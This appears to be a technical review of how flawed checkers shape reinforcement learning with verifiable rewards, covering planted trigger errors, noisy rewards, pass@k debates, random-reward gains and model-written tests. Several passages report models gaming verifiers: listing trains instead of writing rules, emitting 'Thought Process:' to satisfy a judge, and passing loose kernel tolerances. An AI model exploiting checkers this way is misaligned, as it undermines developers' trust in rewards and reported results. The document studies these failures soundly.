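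Conditional advantage helps to explain these outcomes but is hard to use to predict them. The two negative phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, and one was only about twice as common as the other, yet one was harmless and the other ruined the model. To calculate conditional advantage, a developer would also need a perfect checker and advance knowledge of the trigger. The runs lasted at most 300 steps, and a time limit stopped 18 of them earlier.

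The result also depends on how reliably the trigger works and on what the policy already tends to write. When the checker accepted responses containing "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50 percent the policy did not exploit the trigger. An instruction-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python", so the planted error had no effect. But the same model collapsed under most tolerances for approximate answers, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and earned no extra reward for making them exact.

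Occasional access to a perfect checker can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues used one for some training steps and the flawed checker for the rest. Where the flawed checker alone caused a plateau, using the perfect one at one step in ten was mostly enough to reduce the harm to a delay. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted everything and provided no training signal, so the policy learned only from the perfect checker's steps. This approach may suit a developer whose accurate checker, such as expert review, is too expensive to use at every step.

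Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same pattern, as did a shorter run with OLMo3-32B. All these runs used simple arithmetic and errors that the researchers planted.

### Why the published claims disagree

Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang called noisy data "destructive". Both findings can hold because they concern different kinds of errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on every pass through the training data, so a wrong reward for a problem was usually followed by a correct one on the next pass. Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded the same mistake every time the problem appeared.

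Even when checker errors are random, their effect depends on the length and settings of training. The prediction that noisy training catches up with clean training assumes enough steps and no penalty for drifting from the original model, but GRPO normally includes one. Rad and colleagues show that, with such a penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so the policy settles closer to the original model, and further training does not close the gap with clean training.

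Results also vary by model, and training can be unstable even without checker errors. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B fell from a best score of 0.658 to 0.505 at the end of training, even with a perfect checker. The collapse that Lv and colleagues saw in the same model may therefore partly reflect how poorly it trains. Evidence from models other than Qwen is limited. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

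Most of the precise results come from errors that researchers injected. These include the reversal at J = 0, the tolerance for reversed groups, the link between conditional advantage and collapse, and the benefit of occasional perfect checking. Injected errors let researchers change one thing at a time, but real checkers make several kinds of error at once, and these can interact. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that both accepted "Certainly" and rejected English, Qwen3 switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, whereas OLMo3 collapsed completely with the same checker.

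Experiments with natural errors have also produced very different results. Zhang's leaky unit tests did little measurable harm to small models, but Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge came to reward gibberish. Gupta and Joshi report a case from Zhao and colleagues in which 94 percent of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it as an answer. They also cite Helff and colleagues, who found that reward from a rule-based logic checker kept rising after the policy's true performance had stalled.

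Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. They did only one run with each, and the two checkers differ both in how often they err and in how they err, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the larger drop in score.

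## How far the checker limits what a model can gain

Even a checker that never makes a mistake limits what a model can learn from it. There are three separate limits:

- Among the attempts that the checker accepts, the reward cannot favour the better ones.
- Training covers only tasks that have a checker.
- A group in which every attempt fails gives no update, so the policy must already succeed sometimes.

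All three apply to the problems used in training. They do not by themselves cap the model's ability on other problems, because each update changes parameters that the model uses for everything it writes. How much of the improvement carries over to other problems has to be measured, and the results differ widely between models and tests.

### Accepted attempts earn the same reward

The inability to rank accepted attempts follows from GRPO's formula in two lines. Let a and b be two accepted rollouts for the same problem:

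r(a) = r(b) = 1

A(a) = (r(a) − mean) / std = (r(b) − mean) / std = A(b)

Both rollouts share the group's mean and standard deviation, so a quality that does not change the checker's verdict cannot change the advantage. Training may still raise the probability of one rollout more than the other, for example because the policy already writes that kind more often, but not because that rollout is better.

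In the dice problem, a policy can reach 1/3 by counting the 36 outcomes or by arguing that every third whole number is a multiple of 3. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, two count the outcomes, one uses the every-third-number argument, and five treat the eleven possible totals as equally likely. The table shows their advantages on this problem and on a second one, where the task is to find the probability that the total is a multiple of 5.

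| Method | Multiple of 3 | Advantage | Multiple of 5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the 36 outcomes (2 rollouts) | 1/3, correct | +1.29 | 7/36, correct | +1.73 |
| Every third or fifth whole number (1 rollout) | 1/3, correct | +1.29 | 1/5, wrong | −0.58 |
| Eleven equally likely totals (5 rollouts) | 4/11, wrong | −0.77 | 2/11, wrong | −0.58 |

The shortcut gets the same reward as careful counting on the first problem but fails on the second, so training on both favours counting. The shortcut also works for multiples of 2, 4 and 6, so it would never fail on a dataset with only those problems. How much this limit matters depends on the choice of problems as well as on the checker.

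### A checker that accepted lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a checker that could not tell a general rule from a list of examples. Each task describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels. In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a model can also answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which gives the right labels without explaining them. A checker that tests only the labels accepts both answers.

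The stricter check gives the trains and cars new names, keeps the colours, and runs the same answer on the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works. The list fails because it refers to train0, and no train has that name any more.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, each with a different check as the reward, and scored both copies with both checks, out of 10. In the run that rewarded labels, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. When the stricter check was the reward, the gap stayed close to zero. There was only one run per checker, on one kind of task. But the runs differed only in the reward, so this is good evidence that the label checker caused the model to list cases.

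Helff and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in finished models, using 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the label check but failed the stricter one. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Hardest tasks solved under the stricter check | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
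| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

More than 90 percent of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1", followed by the names of other individual cars.

The counts from Helff and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. No model they class as trained without RLVR took a shortcut, but neither did some they class as trained with it, namely OLMo-3 at both sizes and GPT-5 mini at low effort. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for about three quarters of all the shortcuts counted. OpenAI has not published its training methods, so the classification of its models is an assumption. Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 is more informative,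 because the newer model had the same kind of training for longer and began to take shortcuts.

The stricter check also has a limit. In the two-train example, the rule "a train is eastbound if it has no blue car" still passes after the renaming, as does the rule about red cars. Both fit everything in the task, so both earn the full reward. Someone would have to add an example that separates them, such as a westbound train with a green car.

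### Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

A developer who wants sound reasoning faces the same problem with answer checkers, which accept 1/3 whatever argument comes before it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers should still improve reasoning on average. Let q be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups, the average advantages are

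sound reasoning: (1 − q) × (a − b) / σ

flawed reasoning: −q × (a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The difference a − b is Youden's J again, with the answer checker now serving as a test of reasoning. Suppose a quarter of the rollouts reason soundly, and 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the others end in the correct answer. Sound rollouts then get an average advantage of +0.90 and flawed ones −0.30, so the update favours sound reasoning even though the checker reads only the answer.

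This works only if sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce the correct answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, in which case training reinforces bad arguments. The formula also averages over all flawed arguments, and a particular one can do much better than the average. On the first dice problem, the flawed argument about every third whole number always gives the correct answer. If the policy makes a mistake in one out of ten careful counts, counting gets an average reward of 0.9, while the flawed argument gets 1.

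To test the theory, Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training of Qwen2.5-32B and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the solutions. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps through the end of training. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still had flaws. Answer rewards can do little about these flaws, because a problem contributes no update once all its rollouts end in the correct answer.

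The effect on reasoning also varies by task. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracks two measures of reasoning quality, which fell in some of its experiments. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, both improved, from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent. Its explanation is that reasoning is more likely to improve when the task cannot be learned without it. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) notes that such claims are hard to test on most benchmarks because the reasoning is hard to verify. It uses problems whose reasoning a program can verify, such as finding the largest set of activities that fit into a schedule.

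A developer could also use a trained model to score each step of the solution, but this replaces one imperfect checker with another. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43 percent of the reward gained by training against such a model disappeared when the responses were rephrased, so the policy had partly learned to word its steps in ways that scored well.

### Transfer to tasks without a checker

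*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. This is true of the problems used in training, but published findings seem to conflict on whether the model also improves at other tasks. Lyu cites a 2026 conference paper by Hu and colleagues, who found that the benefits of reinforcement learning are largely limited to the domains in its training data, and a 2025 preprint by Huan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning transfers across domains better than supervised fine-tuning. Both can be right, since transfer may be small but still larger than with supervised fine-tuning.

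Much of the transfer that benchmarks show may not exist. Lyu traced most of the multiple-choice gain in four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models to boxed answers, and the same problem could affect many published results. In the 18 recent releases Lyu surveyed, at least 13 of the 17 multiple-choice results outside the training domain relied on software that extracts the answer from generated text.

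The exception was Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, where almost all of the gain remained. Only nine comparisons met the criteria for this pair, but the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the share of the gain due to format is 19.9 percent, far below the share for the smaller models. Model size or the different training recipe may explain the difference.

The same recipe seems to have improved general multiple-choice results, but Wen and colleagues found that a model trained with it did no better on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes a lot of physics. They suspect a mismatch in subject and format, because DAPO trained the model only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while many of Minerva's answers are free-form.

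Another way to separate format from ability is to train the base model on the test's format before comparing it with the trained model. Lyu cites Wang and Heckel, who used additional reinforcement learning to adapt every model to the benchmark. The gap between trained models and their base models then largely disappeared. This could mean that the original training had mostly taught familiarity with the task. But the additional training also changes the base model's parameters, so it might have taught the base model skills that the trained model already had.

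Training a model on one subject can also make it worse at another. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Cai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics without correcting for checker errors, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent.

These experiments measure transfer to fields that the training reward did not cover, but each test still has an answer key. They provide little evidence about writing essays or giving advice, where people or a language model must judge the answers. The closest evidence, from training models to follow explicit constraints, is mixed. The training carried over partly to unseen constraints, but rewarding only constraint-following made general answers worse.

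### Problems the policy never solves

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is 1.6 percent with 16 rollouts and 64 percent with 1,024. Training can in principle learn from such a problem, but with 16 rollouts most of the computing time goes into groups that provide no learning signal. If the policy has no chance of solving the problem, larger groups don't help.

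This raises the question of whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, a researcher samples n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and calculates the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one:

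pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The following made-up example uses two problems to show how training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for large k.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

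Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other groups had trained on mathematics. For code and images, the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. The trained models did better at small k, but their starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

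Yue and colleagues also looked for solutions that the base model could not have produced. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems. The researchers conclude that current RLVR makes existing reasoning easier to sample but does not add new reasoning.

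Changing the training algorithm made little difference. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) remained more than 40 points below the share of problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Sampling 32 rollouts per problem in training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one as k increased.

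A model that learned by imitation did better. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and it stayed well above the base model at every k. Imitation can introduce solutions that the base model would hardly ever write. But R1 is a much larger model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so this comparison does not show where R1's methods of reasoning came from.

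A higher pass@256 is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the 256 answers is correct. Yue and colleagues use it to estimate a model's potential, but a user who asks only once benefits from the rise in pass@1.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of hitting the correct one within 1,024 attempts. Their alternative, chain-of-thought pass@k (CoT-Pass@K), counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by DAPO, running the same 8-billion-parameter judge several times on each solution. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every k up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that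 exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

On MATH-500 and another competition set, the difference was much smaller. The base model could already solve most of those problems within a few attempts, or they may have been in its pretraining data. The result on the AIME also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's hardest decisions by hand and reported results under strict and lenient voting rules. Even so, a judge that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions might be biased toward the trained model's long, orderly style, and repeated votes by the same judge would not remove that bias.

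Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading solutions themselves. They could classify six AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, and they found at least one sound solution for five of them. This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' result, since CoT-Pass@K also requires only one sound solution per problem, but six problems are too few to settle the matter. Yue and colleagues also found the same pattern in programming, where random guesses do not pass unit tests. But weak tests accept some wrong programs, and a model with hundreds of attempts has more chances to write one, so those results may overstate the base model's coverage too.

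Longer training may eventually let a model overtake its base model, a possibility Yue and colleagues left open. Wen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on this question. *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, though it acknowledged a loss in pass@k. It attributes earlier negative results to training in only one domain and stopping too soon. *AceReason-Nemotron*, by Chen and colleagues, reported statistically significant improvements in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on programming problems.

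*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems, usually from easy to hard, can take a model beyond its base model. This could plausibly work because the policy needs some successes on a problem only by the time it trains on that problem. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a harder one from zero to 1 percent, the harder problem begins to produce useful groups. Training still has to start with problems the base model sometimes solves, but it can then move on to problems the base model could not solve.

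### Gains from random rewards

The limits described so far assume that the model learns from the checker's verdicts, but in one experiment most of the gain appeared without them. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

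| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| The untrained model's most common answer, where it was wrong | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Chance | +21.4 | +10.2 |

Zhu and Kang found that some supposedly wrong answers in this kind of data are correct, which weakens the evidence in the third row but not the last. Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward. Rewarding 0.1, 30 or 70 percent of responses gave similar gains at different speeds, while rewarding none had no effect, as the formula requires.

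A random reward has a Youden's J of 0. *Rate or Fate?* predicts no improvement at that value, and the experiments by Rad's and Lv's teams showed almost none. Shao and colleagues' gain must therefore have come from something specific to the model or the training procedure.

In the version of their paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can shift a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. If a word had a probability of 10 percent when the policy wrote the rollouts, clipping blocks further increases once the probability rises above 12 percent and further decreases once it falls below 8 percent. For a word that started at 90 percent, the lower limit is 72 percent, but the upper limit is 108 percent, which no probability can reach.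 Random rewards push each word's probability up and down equally often, but for a word this common, clipping can block only the downward pushes. As a result, words and habits that were already common become more common on average.

One such habit is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code in its reasoning, which rose from 65 to more than 90 percent of responses under random and other uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also encouraged code directly, by prompting for it in one test and rewarding it in another, and accuracy rose significantly both times. This supports the idea that the model already had the ability and improved just by using it more often.

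*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads its choices, and does not extract information from the rewards. It warns that a policy with low entropy can settle on a poor solution, so reducing entropy does not replace the need for an informative reward.

A competing explanation is contamination. If the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data, almost any training that makes the model more confident might help it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model can have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, made the model collapse.

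Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME suggest the same conclusion. On the 2024 problems, random rewards produced two thirds of the gain that correct rewards did. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the training data of every model they used, correct rewards did clearly better, and the changes under the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. However, each year's exam has only 30 problems, and the two years may differ in difficulty.

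Other evidence on contamination is weaker. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That makes leaked training problems less likely, but the model could still have seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had learned to solve would also meet that criterion, so the classification partly assumes the contamination it should establish.

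The strength of the model may also matter. Reinforcing a model's common habits helps only if those habits usually lead to correct answers. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed with the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes lowered their scores, and smaller models generally benefited less than larger ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. But the model families also differ in their pretraining data, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of strength from the effects of contamination or the habit of writing code.

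These explanations are compatible. Clipping can explain how an uninformative reward moves the policy in a consistent direction, and memorized problems or good habits can explain why that direction raises Qwen's scores.

The low starting score also makes the gain look larger. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that, without any training, putting an irrelevant text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as the random rewards added. The untrained score of 49.4 percent therefore understates what the model could already do.

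The 7.7-point difference between the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 may not measure the checker's contribution, because the two runs may have reached their scores in different ways. Correct rewards might have produced much of the same 21-point gain by teaching the model to solve problems. The random run shows only that a gain of that size is possible on this benchmark without any information about which answers are correct. A developer who reports a similar gain for a Qwen model on MATH-500 has therefore not yet shown that the checker contributed to it.

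The same caution applies to comparisons between checkers. If most of the gain would appear with any reward, models trained with a bad checker and a good one will score similarly, and the bad checker will look harmless. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each method on several model families and including a run with uninformative rewards. Newly written problems also help, because a model cannot answer them from memory. The case for crediting the checker is much stronger for OLMo2-7B, which gained significantly only from rewards for correct answers.

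## Who writes the checkers, and how they are tested

Few checkers have a single author. The reward for one mathematics problem can depend on the person who worked out the answer, the group that compiled the dataset, the programmers of an algebra library and the engineers who connected these parts. Language models now write some of the parts, especially tests for programs. Most published methods compare these model-written tests with a trusted source, such as a reference solution. That comparison seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the checker, because published checkers written by people also have serious faults.

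### One open training run

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data and code for its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can trace much of what went into each reward. Ai2's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in four areas.

| Area | Standard of correctness | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | reference answers from public datasets | basic normalization, then a comparison in SymPy |
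| Code | test cases | the program runs on AWS Lambda, Amazon's cloud service |
| Explicit instructions | constraints such as a word limit | a checking function for each constraint |
| General chat | a language model's judgment | the same language model |

For Olmo 3's mathematics training, Ai2 took 3,000 prompts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, 2,584 from DAPO's dataset and 6,602 from AceReason, among others. These datasets consist mostly of existing problems, so the person who worked out an answer may be several steps removed from the training run. SymPy's volunteer programmers, who had no part in Olmo 3, wrote the code that checks whether two expressions are equal.

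Ai2 used 30,186 constraint prompts from Pyatkin and colleagues, whose training data has 54 types of constraint. One programmer's choice about whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two could therefore affect hundreds of prompts.

Models had also influenced what counted as correct before reinforcement learning began. For the imitation stage, Ai2 had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write up to 16 programs for each of many coding prompts, and kept the programs that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 misread a task, the policy would have learned from programs that shared the misreading.

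After the first release, Ai2 continued the same reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors, making further passes over the same prompts. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1, improved from 72.5 to 78.1 percent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from 47.6 to 68.1 percent on IFBench, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The extra training used about 113,000 processor-hours and required no new answers or tests, but each pass also repeated any mistakes in the stored answers.

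### One program for unlimited problems

A programmer can write code that generates problems and computes their answers, instead of collecting existing answers. Reasoning Gym, an open-source library from 2025, has more than 100 such generators with matching checkers, covering subjects such as algebra, logic and games. The following generator produces variants of the dice problem.

```
def make_problem():
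    m = random.choice([2, 3, 4, 5])
    question = f"Two fair dice are thrown. How likely is a total divisible by {m}?"
    hits = 0
    for a in range(1, 7):
        for b in range(1, 7):
            if (a + b) % m == 0:
                hits += 1
    return question, Fraction(hits, 36)
```

If the number of dice and the number of sides also vary, these few lines can supply as many problems as training needs. *VeRA* applies the same idea to existing benchmarks by turning a problem into a text template with slots, a generator that picks valid values for them, and a program that computes the answer. Someone has to validate this specification once, and then it can produce new problems and their answers with almost no further work.

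A mistake in the generator spreads just as easily. If the programmer had treated the eleven possible totals as equally likely, all four variants would have the wrong answer. Abrich found a similar pattern in AppWorld and WorkArena, whose tasks also come from templates. Abrich grouped runs that applied the same edit to tasks from the same template, and in 107 of the 109 groups the checker gave every run the same verdict. Checking a thousand problems from one generator may therefore reveal little more than checking ten, so examining more generators is more useful.

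### Faults in published checkers

Checkers can accept wrong answers even when a task seems easy to verify. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built MathConstruct, a benchmark of 126 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, and argued that a program can easily verify such answers. According to Abrich, an anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2027 tested the released checkers on 127 invalid constructions, and they accepted all of them. Checking a construction is therefore easy only after someone has listed every condition the object must meet. Attackers crafted the invalid answers, so the result does not show how often a model would earn undeserved credit.

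Written guidance does not prevent such omissions either. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends counting the new records a run creates, but the tests for two of the templates Abrich audited do not count them.

KernelBench has a different problem. It asks models to write GPU kernels, small programs that carry out an operation in parallel on a graphics processor and have nothing to do with Lean's kernel. Some developers use its verdicts as a training reward. The checker runs the submitted program and a reference program on a few random inputs, and it accepts the submission if every number in the output satisfies

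|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

Checkers need some allowance because two correct programs can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. But *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the allowance makes the check meaningless. One problem applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, to 393,216 numbers at once. The average share is about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the fixed allowance of 0.01, so a program that outputs only zeros passes.

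The choice of inputs hides other mistakes. KernelBench's random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so a program can leave out a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and still give the right output. More trials don't help, because none of them contain a negative number.

To measure such gaps, Du and colleagues planted faults in correct programs for 188 of the problems. They counted 7,384 faults for which they had a valid input that makes the program fail. The official check missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9 percent.

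| Type of fault | Example | Faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a plus sign becomes a minus sign | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | two axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Meaning | a tie broken the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | the last incomplete block of data dropped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | parallel threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | sums kept in a less precise number format | 271 | 78.6% |

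The overall rate depends on how many faults of each type the researchers planted. If each type had equal weight, the rate would be about 28 percent. The share of a model's wrong programs that KernelBench accepts could differ from both figures, because it depends on the mistakes that model makes. Du and colleagues argue that real bugs in GPU programs are concentrated in the types that the check misses most. If so, even 28 percent could be too low.

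Repairing such checkers by hand is slow. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on 480 tasks, an average of about 50 minutes per task, including tasks they retired rather than repaired. At that rate, a training set of 5,000 repository tasks would take one engineer about two years.

### Models that write tests

A language model can write thousands of tests in the time an engineer needs for one. Inventing the inputs is the easier part, since any list of numbers will do for the function that returns the second-largest distinct number. Each test also needs an expected result. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey based on 95 sources, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) emphasize that a test's value depends on where that result comes from. If a model runs program B from the earlier example on the list 3, 5, 5 and records the output, the test will expect 5. Program B will then pass,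 and a correct program, which returns 3, will fail. The expected results still come from the faulty code if one model describes what the code does and another model writes tests from that description.

Most methods solve this with a reference solution. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, built a test writer called CodeRM in four steps:

1. They took coding problems and solutions from existing datasets.
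2. Llama 3.1 70B wrote tests for each problem, and they kept only tests that the dataset's solution passed.
3. A weaker model wrote wrong solutions, and they discarded tests that failed to reject them.
4. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the remaining tests.

The researchers used CodeRM to choose among finished programs, not to provide a training reward. They selected the program that passed the most tests. On HumanEval+, choosing at random among programs written by Llama 3 8B gave a correct one 53.6 percent of the time, while choosing with CodeRM's tests did so 72.0 percent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model's tests did equally well.

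More tests generally made the choice more accurate, but this advantage might not carry over to training. When a faulty test rejects a correct program, the program loses one vote out of 100 in a vote, but it loses the whole reward if the reward is all-or-nothing. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *CVeDRL* that many of the tests in CodeRM's training data are incorrect, even though a reference solution had passed each one.

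Ma and colleagues took the reference solutions for CodeRM's training data from two sources. One, TACO, consists of programming challenges from sites such as Codeforces. The other draws partly on Magicoder-OSS-Instruct, where a language model wrote both the problems and the solutions, so some of the reference solutions treated as correct also came from a model.

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller test writer, with 0.6 billion parameters. They ran each test on a correct program and gave a reward of −2 if the test crashed and −1.5 if it failed. In the basic version of the reward, a passing test received the share of the program's branches that it exercised. The test writer is the policy here, and the correct program is its checker. This reward also has a loophole, because a test can exercise every branch by calling a function with many inputs, yet require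 only that it return something. Such a test would accept almost any wrong program. Shi and colleagues report that their test writer helps to select correct programs, so at least some of its tests must check more than this.

*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) largely closed this loophole by rewarding tests for catching mistakes. Of the basic reward, 20 percent depended on the reference program passing the tests, and 80 percent on the share of deliberately damaged copies of that program that the tests rejected. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this reward caught 49.9 percent of the damaged copies on one benchmark, using 2.6 tests on average, while a 27-billion-parameter model without this training caught 30.5 percent.

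Other methods train a test writer and a program writer together. In UTRL, which Liang and colleagues describe as adversarial, the test writer earns reward for exposing mistakes in the other model's programs, and the program writer for passing the tests. The test writer could earn reward by writing tests that no program could pass, so UTRL counts only tests that a reference solution passes. CURE doesn't need reference solutions. It rewards tests that correct programs pass and wrong ones fail, using the tests that came with the dataset to determine which programs are correct. Shi and colleagues cite CURE as evidence that training on tests and code together makes the code more robust.

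These methods reduce what people have to supply but do not eliminate it. UTRL needs a reference solution for each training problem but no tests, while CURE needs tests instead of a solution. Once trained, both models can write tests for problems that have neither a solution nor tests, but then nothing filters out their mistakes.

### A separate checker for each theorem

Models can also write whole checkers. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write one for each of several thousand false mathematical claims. They started with true theorems and removed one condition from each. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6. Without the second condition, the claim is that every even number is divisible by 6, and the policy has to find a counterexample such as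 4. A checker for this claim needs only two tests:

```
def conditions(n):
    return [n % 2 == 0, n % 6 != 0]
```

The first entry shows whether the number meets the remaining condition, and the second shows whether it violates the conclusion. The number 4 does both, 12 does not violate the conclusion, and 9 does not meet the condition.

Removing one condition at a time produced 18,262 candidate claims. Gemini wrote checkers for 12,376 of them, and automatic filters reduced these to 4,707. Many of the claims concern groups, rings or real functions, where no short program can test a condition completely. A checker might test whether a function is positive by evaluating it at a finite number of points. Zouak and colleagues decided that judging such code by reading it would be slow and subjective, so they audited its verdicts instead.

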